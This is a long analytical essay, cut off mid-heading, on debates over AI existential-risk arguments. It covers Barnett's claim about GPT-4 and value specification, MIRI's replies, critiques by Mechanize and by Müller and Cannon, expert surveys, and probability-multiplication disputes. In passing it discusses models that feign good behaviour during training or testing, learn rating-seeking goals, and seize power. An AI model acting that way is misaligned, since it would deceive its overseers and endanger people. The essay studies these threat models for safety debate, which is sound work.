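Barnett posted a short version of his argument in April 2023 and the full one in October. It has five premises.

1. Understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them are three different achievements. To specify them is to produce an explicit function that says how good any outcome is, that agrees fairly well with ordinary people's judgements, and that programmers can use. A machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or say nothing.
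2. MIRI never said that AI would fail to understand human values, and always said that making it care would be hard.
3. MIRI also said that specifying them would be hard.
4. GPT-4 nearly does this already. Anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome is good, and its answers are close to those of an average person.
5. An average person's judgement is good enough, because MIRI's own examples asked for nothing better.

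He concluded that specifying values had turned out easier than MIRI had portrayed it, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want) somewhat easier than it had previously thought. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that anyone had solved alignment.

The premise that MIRI called specification hard needed the most evidence. Besides the texts above, Barnett cited Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment. It defines the "value identification problem" as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from other outcomes, and lists the complexity of human value as a central difficulty. Yudkowsky had also argued from that complexity that friendly AI would be hard to build. In a 2016 talk, he explained why one should expect alignment to be hard with a fable about programmers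 who give an AI the wrong utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes.

Barnett thought people had also misremembered Bensinger's essay, whose title suggests a genie that knows your wish and ignores it. In the essay, the genie is completely devoted to the goal its programmers wrote but doesn't care about the goal they meant to write. On this reading, the disaster happens because the programmers specified the goal badly.

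At the top of his post, Barnett linked to a summary by a commenter called Linch and said he largely agreed with it. Linch asked readers to imagine learning in 2000 that a hundred-line computer program could specify human values perfectly. Linch argued that they should conclude that human values are fairly simple, and that they would have less to worry about than before, though they would still have to get an AI to optimise for those values. According to Linch, such a program more or less existed by 2023, though it was buried in GPT-4's weights and judged about as well as a person at the 85th percentile. Barnett added that he was making no claim about whether human values are fragile, in the sense that a small error in specifying them could ruin everything. He later said that their simplicity wasn't his main point either. He cared more about having an explicit, easily obtained statement of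 them that developers could use in training.

### What MIRI's writers replied

Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter issue *AI #33: Cool New Interpretability Paper* (2023) quoted several of the main replies by name. Yudkowsky wrote that putting something into an AI's preferences is different from putting it into the AI's predictive model, and that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because developers would have to get something large and intricate into the preferences. Installing any preference was already unreliable, in his view, and a complicated one made it more dangerous. He admitted that people wrote the older texts before GPT-4 existed, and so didn't stress at every point that a superintelligence would easily predict human answers, but wrote that if anyone had asked whether it would, "I guarantee we would have said yes."

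Bensinger argued that an AI gains an understanding of human values as part of its general ability, without necessarily coming to care about them. In his view, reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because a system that reasons badly about human psychology will probably also reason badly about chemistry and do worse at its tasks. Bad preferences don't have the same effect, since being less moral needn't make anyone worse at astrophysics.

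A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers can design training to penalize bad preferences. If half of the training examples reward the system for acting well, it loses as much reward for bad preferences as for false beliefs. In the comments on Barnett's post, Bensinger replied with the example of a machine whose makers want it to care about diamonds, but which really wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that producing diamonds is currently the best way to get its digits, it behaves just like a machine that loves diamonds, so training rewards both equally. 1a3orn was not persuaded, arguing that developers control every reward and can make the rewards more fine-grained as the system improves. This is a real disagreement about alignment, but Barnett's argument did not depend on who was right, since he had left the problem of making AI care unsolved.

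Other replies did address Barnett's argument. Someone had summarized his position as saying that specifying human values now took only a line of code, something like "call GPT and ask it what's good". Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Since humans can already make these judgments, he asked what a machine with the same ability added. Barnett's defenders answered that a model responds instantly, can take in the whole context and is always available, so developers can consult it millions of times while training another system. Barnett told the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that he had roughly this in mind. A future model would grade outcomes, and its grades would serve as the reward for training an agent. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction, but this assumed that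 somebody also found a way to make the agent adopt the intended goal. Kokotajlo said that sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem".

The AI researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, argued that a shorter description of human values doesn't help by itself. As Mowshowitz quotes him, a better model of the world makes every goal easier to state, including the bad ones, so what matters is how simple the desired goal is compared with the alternatives. Suppose a better model cuts the description of human values from 1,000 bits to 100, and that of "whatever earns a high rating" from 500 bits to 20. If training favours the simplest goal that fits the data, the machine will still learn to pursue high ratings, because that goal is still the simpler of the two.

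John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, tried to explain MIRI's position by imagining a machine that simulates all of physics and so predicts people's answers perfectly. It would pass any test of moral knowledge, but nothing inside it would correspond to "human values" in a form that a programmer could point to and make its goal. Wentworth thought that MIRI's writers would have accepted this account about as readily in 2016 as in 2023. He also wrote that neither he nor they had ever explained these ideas very clearly, and that most of their arguments were attempts to fit a difficult model into "leaky analogies".

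### Who misread whom

Much of the argument was about a claim Barnett had not made. Yudkowsky told him to start again if close reading had convinced him that Yudkowsky in 2008 expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding humans. Soares answered that his 2016 paper had never said it was hard to get AI to understand human values. Barnett replied to both that he had explicitly disowned that reading. In an addendum, he complained that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread him in the same way and that readers had upvoted their replies anyway, which he said made him pessimistic about having a nuanced conversation on LessWrong.

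Barnett was largely right that people had misread him. The version they answered already included his statement that MIRI people had never thought the problem was merely getting AI to understand human values. Soares apologised for making him repeat himself, but wrote that he could still "only barely maybe half-see" the point. Bensinger thanked Barnett for a clarification and said he now better understood why Barnett thought specification differed from skill with language. Lauro Langosco, who disagreed with Barnett about the history, admitted to making the same mistake on a first reading.

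Barnett's post caused some of the confusion. After the first replies appeared, Barnett added the paragraph that most clearly separates specifying values from understanding them. One reader admitted that their eyes had "sort of glazed over" at an earlier passage making the distinction, because so much of the rest sounded like the familiar mistake. Barnett and Yudkowsky also used different terms. Yudkowsky distinguishes between what an AI predicts and what it prefers, and a function that developers can read and copy into another program belongs to neither category until somebody uses it. Someone thinking in these terms would naturally hear praise for GPT-4's moral judgement as praise for its predictions.

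Even a fair-minded reader could easily misread Barnett, as Mowshowitz did in his newsletter. Writing before MIRI's writers had replied at length, he took Barnett to be arguing that GPT-4 has common-sense morality and that MIRI's people were "being dense" in refusing to learn from it. When he posted the draft under Barnett's post, someone told him that he had missed a subtler claim about specification. His answer still addressed the real disagreement. He argued that GPT-4's answers reflect what people consciously approve of when they rate a chatbot. He thought this works well enough for now, but that a far more powerful system could exploit any gap between what people approve of and what they want.

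Barnett later described a conversation he kept having. He would say that language models carry out people's intentions, and someone would reply that nobody had ever doubted they would understand those intentions. He would explain that he meant what the models did, and get the same reply. One reader argued more convincingly that people worried about AI had always expected weak systems to behave well, because a system too weak to seize power has little to gain from trying. The reader quoted a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which machines become safer as they become smarter, a promising new one behaves perfectly in testing, and disaster follows. Barnett replied that this would rebut him only if today's models were pretending to be benevolent, which he did not believe.

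The reader was right about the history, because Bostrom had published that passage in 2014. The passage also addressed Barnett's claim about behaviour, which the usual reply did not. But relying on it is a partial concession, since someone who expected weak systems to behave well either way can't call their good behaviour a surprise or learn much from it.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his 2007 essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had thought it very difficult to get superintelligences to understand or predict human values, which "would obviously be false". He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning how long a complete description of them would have to be, and that its example did not involve an AI. That complexity mattered to a larger argument about what a superintelligence would need to value.

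The note is correct about what the essay does not claim. The remark that the example contains no AI is less convincing, because Yudkowsky himself used the point in an argument about AI, and a reader in the essay's comments had said that "of course" its lessons about genies were meant for artificial intelligences. The note names nobody, and it does not answer Barnett, who had never accused the essay of saying that AI would fail to understand human values.

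About a year after his post, Barnett wrote that he stood by its content but had been "too careless with my language", and that people had misread it in a predictable direction. He also regretted arguing within MIRI's framing. He restated his target as a belief common among people theorising about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong. They believed that developers would give an AI a goal and it would pursue that goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme. He said that language models don't do this.

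Barnett's restatement came very close to the misreading he was trying to avoid. He described an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can, and said that in the old story it would "misinterpret the instruction" by taking it too literally. In the versions that MIRI's writers defend, the machine may know exactly what the instruction meant and still pursue paperclips, because making paperclips is the goal it ended up with.

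### What MIRI did and did not claim

No one in the dispute produced a quotation in which MIRI said a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. Bensinger wrote the opposite in 2013, and so did Soares in 2016. Barnett, who had every reason to look for such a quotation, granted from the start that MIRI had never held the view. Critics who attribute it to MIRI are therefore attacking a straw man, and so was Pinker when he described the danger as one of elementary misunderstandings. Barnett wrote in April 2023 that people outside MIRI "often" made this mistake, and changed this to "sometimes" in October. This clears MIRI but not every proponent, since nobody searched the others' writings.

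People also disagreed about what MIRI had expected of weaker systems. A commenter, Gallabytes, wrote that everybody agreed about superintelligence and that the dispute was "entirely about the things that you encounter before superintelligence". Gallabytes said Yudkowsky had very clearly thought that AI would not grasp human concepts until it was superintelligent or very nearly so, and that this was a major part of the problem. Bensinger had already conceded part of this, writing that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early". But he was fairly sure that telling Yudkowsky in 2008 that this would happen would not have made him feel that a major part of the problem had gone away.

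Barnett offered further evidence of those expectations. In 2010 somebody wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." A commenter looked up the context and found that the writer had been comparing AI to chess programs, which took only a few decades to go from making legal moves to beating grandmasters. Yudkowsky was agreeing that superintelligence would follow soon after machines understood English. This has no bearing on how hard alignment is, but it helps explain why early writers gave so little thought to using a machine's grasp of language to align it, since they expected such a machine to come too late to be much use.

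Barnett has better evidence for his claim that MIRI called specification hard. "No easy task" and "implausible if not impossible" are plain statements, although the second is about writing values out by hand. The same document recommends learning them from data, which is how GPT-4 learned what it knows about human values. GPT-4's success therefore supports MIRI's proposed remedy more than it refutes MIRI's warning. Barnett partly acknowledged this when he wrote that the complexity of value mostly shows that people need to have an AI learn human values instead of coding them by hand. He can still say that the remedy worked sooner and better than MIRI had suggested. Langosco objected more narrowly that he had found no text, among those Barnett cited or anywhere else, in which MIRI called it hard to build something with GPT-4's understanding of human values and its willingness to answer honestly.

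After Barnett explained what he meant by specification, Bensinger replied that he didn't think MIRI had "ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem". This appears to conflict with Soares's 2017 talk, in which he named the design of a value learning process as half of the critical work. The two can be reconciled, because Soares says that in his own paper "value learning" meant getting an AI to act towards what people value, which includes making it care. But a listener in 2017 who took the flooded room as a warning about badly written objectives was following Soares's own explanation of it.

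Tor Økland Barstad, who said he had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, wrote that MIRI's emphasis on filling cauldrons had puzzled him, he thought as early as 2016. A colleague who had worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example explained that it was about theory. Filling a bucket is a simple job, yet nobody could write down a formal goal that would reliably get it done without serious side effects. The colleague added that MIRI would probably still have used the story in 2016 if neural networks had already been filling buckets, but would now choose a less confusing one. Bensinger said they should have been more explicit about the importance of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its makers intend.

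The answer also depends on how good a specification has to be. The Arbital passage that Barnett relied on most says that the right function "probably solves the whole problem", but that function would take a complete physical description of the universe and return "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". GPT-4 takes a paragraph of text and returns what a sensible person might say. If a superintelligence searches for whatever scores highest, small errors in the scoring could be disastrous. In a 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky had imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays a single optimised experience until the end of time. By that standard, GPT-4 has not come close to solving the problem.

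Barnett replied that the burning building and the cauldron suggest a much lower standard. He said that any adult knows not to blow up the building, and that GPT-4 does too. One reader called this a motte and bailey, in which people tell stories about failures of common sense but retreat to a demand for near-perfect values when challenged. Barnett also quoted Yudkowsky's later statement that the difficulty was not about perfect goals, and that existing methods could not be expected even to keep an AI from killing literally everyone. MIRI's sympathisers disagreed on how to answer. One said that the necessary standard had always been far above ordinary human judgement. Bensinger replied that this was not the crux, and that he would be content with an AI that safely built some particular technology and then shut itself down, without solving any moral philosophy. He worried that even such a modest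 goal takes many bits to specify and that nobody knows how to instil it in an AI.

The case for AI existential risk would survive if specification turned out to be easy. Developers with a perfect statement of human values would still have to build a machine that acted on it, and Barnett agreed that nobody had shown how. The case would be weaker, though, because developers would have one less thing to get wrong. People disagree about how much weaker. Soares has said that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, which leaves only a small share for choosing the target. One writer on MIRI's side granted that it would be a small piece of good news if language models ended up at the centre of advanced AI, because people might then get human-readable sentences into the middle of its thinking. But the writer thought this was far outweighed by the bad news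 that AI had come from deep learning, whose workings are so hard to inspect.

Barnett's restated claim about LessWrong around 2015 is harder to check, because it concerns what a whole community believed, and he offered no count. To test it, someone would have to read a fair sample of posts from those years and count how many writers expected an AI to follow a badly written goal to the letter, how many expected it to misunderstand, and how many expected it to understand and not care. Asking the participants now is a poor substitute. One reader who reviewed Barnett's post suggested that people in middle age conveniently forget what they used to believe, and that someone who read the old essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008.

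## Which proponent should a critic answer?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett was asking what MIRI used to believe, so it was obvious whose arguments he should address. By November 2025 he had founded Mechanize, a company to automate human work, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He wanted to answer everyone who thought his work would destroy the world, but it was much less clear whose arguments that meant. Barnett and colleagues complained that the AI safety community has "no standard argument to respond to", although Eliezer Yudkowsky is its central figure. So they answered the book he wrote with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which in their view "comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom".

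### The argument over Mechanize's target

Readers disputed this choice in comments on a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people take AI risk seriously. One reader, Tristan, found the case for AI doom fairly convincing but thought the book made it badly. Tristan accepted that there was no standard text, but said that a critic can read several and answer the best form of the argument, as academics routinely do. Barnett and colleagues spend much of the essay denying that AIs will have alien preferences. Tristan called this a red herring, because a superintelligent human who wanted different things from everyone else would also be dangerous. Tristan and some friends had found flaws in the book too, but had then looked for ways to repair them, and wished Barnett and colleagues had done the same.

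Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged the reposting, asked where the better version was. The book is Yudkowsky and Soares's most recent statement and they took care over it, so a reviewer can reasonably assume that it is their best. Scholars of Aristotle compare every version of an argument, but few people do this for living writers. Bouchard added that two other reviewers, Will MacAskill and Clara Collier, had complained that the book differed too little from the pair's earlier writing. If so, the older texts are unlikely to contain a better version. An argument without alien preferences would be Tristan's own, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject it. Bouchard granted that refuting them would not refute the AI safety community as a whole.

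Bouchard was right about how to review a book, but the essay begins by promising to engage with everyone who says Mechanize's work will destroy the world, and one of its arguments doesn't apply to all of them. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. This works against Yudkowsky and Soares but not against Tristan, who would fear the superintelligent human too. Other parts of the essay apply more widely. Barnett and colleagues argue that AIs will spend a long time partly able to resist control, much as Microsoft can today, and that people will use that time to find and fix problems. This counts against anyone who expects a sudden jump in power.

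The book may also be a poor guide to why its authors are so sure. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, calls it a "101-level book" that they deliberately kept short for the general public. According to Harms, a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as the authors "is making an error", because their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. If so, a critic who shows that the book fails to justify near-certainty has shown something Harms already accepts. But critics did not witness those years of work, so they can only answer what the authors publish.

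### Four ways of choosing

Barnett and colleagues chose the most influential proponent they could find, but influence depends on the audience. Yudkowsky matters most on LessWrong and among people who work on AI safety. Bostrom made the subject respectable to many academics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, has probably reached more of the public than either. Refuting an influential proponent is useful because it shows that a bad argument has persuaded many people, but the risk could still be real. Refuting Hinton may not show even that, since many people worry because someone with his record does, whatever his reasons.

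Someone who mainly wants to know whether the risk is real should look for the strongest argument, regardless of who made it or how many people have read it. A good candidate is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which assigns a probability to each of its six premises. If Carlsmith's argument fails, sloppier versions of it fail too. But an argument can also be strong because it concludes very little. Chappell's "ultra-minimal" case is hard to refute, but it supports only caution and research, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence. A critic who opposes a ban has to answer the argument for a ban, even if it is the weaker of the two.

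A critic who answers the most typical proponent is usually answering a composite view rather than any particular person's. Refuting a composite like Grace's basic case shows that a common line of reasoning is bad, but some believers may still have better reasons. A composite can also combine claims that no single person accepts together, in which case the critic has attacked a straw man even though each claim has real proponents.

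The most careful proponent might be Stuart Russell, who stated his coffee robot example as a formal problem with explicit assumptions. Refuting his argument would not refute every other proponent's, however. Russell worries mainly about machines that efficiently pursue an objective people have specified badly, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce preferences that bear no simple relation to what the developers asked for. If developers learned to write down exactly what they wanted, much of Russell's worry would go away, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be nearly as worried as before. For the same reason, Barnett's 2023 claim that GPT-4 had made values easier to specify weakened Russell's argument more than theirs.

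A critic can reasonably follow any of these rules, as long as the conclusion covers only the people whose argument the critic has answered. Barnett and colleagues mostly respect this limit, since they conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares have very weak evidence for an extreme thesis. But their opening suggests a wider target, so readers who remember it better than the ending will think the essay has shown more than it has.

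### How far proponents agree

The choice would matter much less if proponents all believed roughly the same thing. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) tested this in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible. In the scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people lose control of them. In a slower version, AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other two were a war that AI made worse and deliberate misuse of AI.

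The median probability for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. 64 per cent of them gave at least three of the scenarios a probability of 10 per cent or less, but for every scenario at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

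The result matters to critics because little of the estimated risk depended on Bostrom's scenario. A researcher who put the total risk from AI at 10 per cent, and attributed 12 per cent of that to the scenario in *Superintelligence*, would still put the risk at 8.8 per cent if a critic showed that the scenario was impossible and nothing else changed. Since their first year in the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario, though Clarke and colleagues point out that some may only have decided that another catastrophe would come first. The median respondent still attributed half of the total risk to the three scenarios in which AI systems take over or go wrong, so critics of that general idea had many people to answer.

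Researchers who work on the same subject for the same employer also disagree. Yudkowsky's 2022 post "AGI Ruin" lists 43 reasons to expect disaster. That August, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the reactions of eight members of its alignment team in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Nine of Yudkowsky's claims drew the most agreement, including that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. The team was divided on another sixteen, including the claim that the world can't cooperate to avoid building AGI.

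Four claims drew the most disagreement. One was that somebody must use AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a large task that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Most of the team disliked the idea of a single drastic step by a small group. One member expected a few people to want to build an extremely ambitious AI and most of the world to support not building it. Team members also rejected Yudkowsky's complaint that there is no plan, because they did not think the world needed the kind of plan he seemed to have in mind.

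Barnett and colleagues later attacked two claims hardest. One was that developers will face a "first critical try" at which alignment has to work. Four people commented on it, and all four mostly agreed, though two called it misleading. The other was the claim about alien preferences. The team was divided over a similar claim, that AI would think in ways utterly alien to us. Several of these researchers would therefore have sided with a critic who refuted the claim about alien preferences, and would still have worried about AI.

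Eight people from one laboratory can't represent everyone, and both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT. The DeepMind team also wished it had asked for separate scores for agreement and importance, because people often agreed with a claim but disagreed about how much it mattered to the risk.

Comparing p(doom) figures does not solve the problem, because they can measure different things. A commenter on another survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, observed that its estimates seemed notably higher than those of Carlsmith, the philosopher Toby Ord and several others. But Carlsmith counted one kind of catastrophe before 2070, Ord counted everything in the next hundred years, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano counted one kind of alignment failure. Surveys of experts in general have a similar difficulty, because the typical expert's estimate depends on which group is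 asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, and technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent.

### Müller and Cannon's "standard argument"

Philosophers often deal with a scattered literature by reconstructing the argument themselves. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) drew mainly on Bostrom and Russell to reconstruct what they called the standard argument. Its first premise, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

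Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, they say, it means general intelligence like ours, only more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A simpler argument with the same fault is that a feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise is true in one sense of "light", but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

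They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can examine their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this is a strange way to spend a life, and a machine far more intelligent than us could presumably reconsider its goals too.

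If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is hard to support. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to think like the general. But they argue that a machine that can reconsider its task in this way should also be able to notice that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they see no good reason why it would have all the dangerous thoughts but none of the moral ones.

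Müller and Cannon consider two replies a proponent could make. The first is that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. But then the proponent could not say that human extinction was worse than the alternative, except as a matter of taste. The second is that the machine might see what is right but lack any motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon think this is possible but needs its own defence, and that a proponent who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that there is no sound argument yet for existential risk from AI, but accept that they may have missed one and that the subject deserves study.

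The authors then asked LessWrong for criticism in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* (2021). A commenter called Steve replied that most proponents do not hold the first premise. According to Steve, they believe that superintelligent AI *could* be out of control, and the more pessimistic ones consider the probability unacceptably high, but very few say that it definitely would be. One author answered that they had meant "definitely", but that perhaps the argument did not require it and so had "a different shape".

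Müller and Cannon's reading of the orthogonality thesis is a more serious problem. They take it to deny any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's thesis, which they quote, is only that more or less any intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, which allows for a machine that thinks about ethics. One commenter wrote that agents can consider whatever propositions they like, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them". Another, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that the machine could discover most of them, but asked why knowing that paperclips were morally wrong would make it stop producing them. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility as their second way out. Contrary to what they say, it is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because such a machine would be highly intelligent and still have a terrible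 goal.

Steve thought a machine might also be too busy to reflect. He imagined one that destroys all life, covers the galaxies with computers and proves every theorem about Go. Thirty million years later it stops to think and realises that Go doesn't matter. He did not expect this to happen, but the example shows that a machine capable of moral insight could reach it far too late.

Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation fails against Bostrom, since his orthogonality thesis can be true of general intelligence if knowing what is right does not always make an agent do it. Their point about probability is stronger. A thesis about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible doesn't show which are likely, and a machine that reflects on its goals might tend to improve them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the related complaint that proponents defend the thesis as a claim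 about what is possible and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely.

When a commenter told Müller and Cannon that valid arguments with plausible premises existed and that they hadn't looked hard or charitably enough, one of them replied that the challenge was to present one, adding, "Oddly, we do not seem to have that." This was a fair demand, and others outside MIRI's circle have made the same complaint. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, agrees that warnings about AI typically came without systematic arguments, and supplies one. He argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI that could disempower humanity, and that competition will then lead somebody to build it. Because aligning such AI is hard, some of it will be misaligned, and misaligned AI will try to take power because power is useful for many goals. A critic can reject any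 of these premises, but none of them depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon's objection would then become a reason to doubt the premise about misalignment, because a sufficiently intelligent machine might correct its own goals.

### Multiplying the steps

Once someone has written the case as a list of steps, people naturally estimate how likely each step is and multiply the probabilities. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about a third.

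The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used these figures in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Harms answered him in 2026. Bulldog's own estimates were lower. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds dangerous superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gave a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and if it doesn't, a 70 per cent chance that researchers find better methods in time. If those fail too, he gave a 60 per cent chance that a frightening near miss leads people to shut the technology down, and if they don't, a 20 per cent chance that AI can't defeat humanity anyway. Disaster requires all five protections to fail, so on his estimates its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent.

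Bulldog called a risk of that size insane and urged readers to work on alignment. He is therefore a proponent himself, though he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident.

People at MIRI have long distrusted this method. About ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had named it the multiple stage fallacy and described three ways it goes wrong. People don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones happened. They forget that there may be several routes to the same result. And they tend to give each step a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. In a well-known example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by giving him even odds at each of six stages.

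Harms thought Bulldog had made all three mistakes. He asked why Bulldog had treated ordinary training and better methods separately instead of asking only whether alignment succeeds. Bulldog gave each a 30 per cent chance of failing, which implies a 9 per cent chance that both fail and a 91 per cent chance that alignment succeeds. Someone asked the single question might well say 70 per cent, which would put the risk of disaster at 8.6 per cent. Bulldog also listed reinforcement learning as a reason to expect the better methods to work, although by that point he was supposed to be assuming that it had failed. If its failure lowered the chance that other methods work from 70 to 40 per cent, Bulldog's estimate of the risk would double to 5.2 per cent.

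Splitting can also make disaster look likely. Harms pointed out that if you divide the next century into years and give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, you get a 63 per cent chance that it kills everyone. That 99 per cent sounds generous for a year like 2093 does not justify the conclusion.

Bulldog had replied to the fallacy in his review. He said he was explicitly assuming at each step that the earlier protections had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of accepting a long story without noticing how many things have to go right for it to be true. He thought each step towards extinction remained doubtful even if the earlier ones had happened, unlike Trump's stages, where a candidate who survived the first three would probably survive the rest. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects multiplication altogether, but it does not answer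 Harms's complaint about double counting, which is about the numbers Bulldog used.

The dispute also does not show that Bulldog attacked a straw man. Harms described the strawmanning as "pretty minimal" and praised him for seeing that the book's main argument does not depend on how fast AI takes off. But two of Bulldog's steps are that nobody may build superintelligence and that people may shut the technology down after a near miss. Neither is an objection to the claim in the book's title, which is about what happens *if* anyone builds it. Without those two steps, his figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7 per cent. This is nearly three times his headline figure but still far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so most of the disagreement remains.

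Bulldog also put the chance of catastrophic misuse at 8 per cent and counted it separately, so his 2.6 per cent covers misaligned AI, not all AI existential risk. Harms added routes that the five steps leave out, such as a gradual loss of influence as people struggle to compete with machines. Critics who multiply probabilities need to say which of these routes they have considered.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises in his 2021 report, so critics did not impose this method on the case. His premises were that building the relevant kind of AI would be possible and affordable by 2070 (65 per cent), that people would have strong incentives to build it (80 per cent), that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that looked attractive (40 per cent), that some misaligned systems would seek power in damaging ways (65 per cent), that this would permanently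 disempower humanity (40 per cent), and that the result would be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). The product is about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Proponents who object to the method when Bulldog uses it should also object to Carlsmith's report.

### Which critic should a proponent answer?

Proponents also choose whom to answer, and they often choose Yann LeCun. He once wrote that if anyone built a malevolent AGI, people would merely need to build a specialised AI to destroy it. He ended with "Checkmate" and a mock tag saying he wasn't being really serious. Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, replied anyway, noting that LeCun had expressed scepticism about the risk before. LeCun made the same argument in earnest when he debated Russell in 2019, so Muehlhauser was answering a view LeCun held, even though replying to that remark looks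 like picking an easy target.

The public debate in June 2023 that pitted Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell led to a similar complaint. A proponent reviewed the arguments in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, and a commenter accused him of being selective. The proponent admitted that he was worried about the future of his three adult sons and that his analysis "may be clouded by emotions". LeCun faces the same accusation. In the LessWrong discussion *Is Yann LeCun strawmanning AI x-risks*, one reader wanted him at least to tell his audience that better arguments existed. Another suspected that LeCun had looked at those arguments and didn't think they were strong.

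In 2023 Nielsen looked for a work arguing that the risks of superintelligence were mostly ordinary ones that humanity knows how to handle, but found none as deep as the proponents' best. He instead recommended three short pieces, by Zador and LeCun, by Grace, and by the AI researcher David Krueger. Grace and Krueger both take the risk seriously, so only Zador and LeCun's article in *Scientific American* was by committed critics.

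A proponent who wants to reach the public can reasonably choose to answer LeCun, because he is famous and many people trust him. But answering him does not address Grace's doubts about how much power intelligence brings, or Barnett and colleagues' argument that people will have time to correct dangerous systems. A proponent who claims to have answered the critics has to answer those as well.

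## Is the case a Pascal's mugging?

Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent, far below Yudkowsky's estimate, and still urged readers to work on alignment. Many proponents similarly argue that human extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it is worth a lot of effort to remove. Critics call this a Pascal's mugging because the argument sets no minimum probability. If 2.6 per cent is enough, a millionth of that may be enough too, and then anyone with a sufficiently frightening story can demand your money. Proponents usually reply that the chances they have in mind are far larger than that.

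### The mugger's offer

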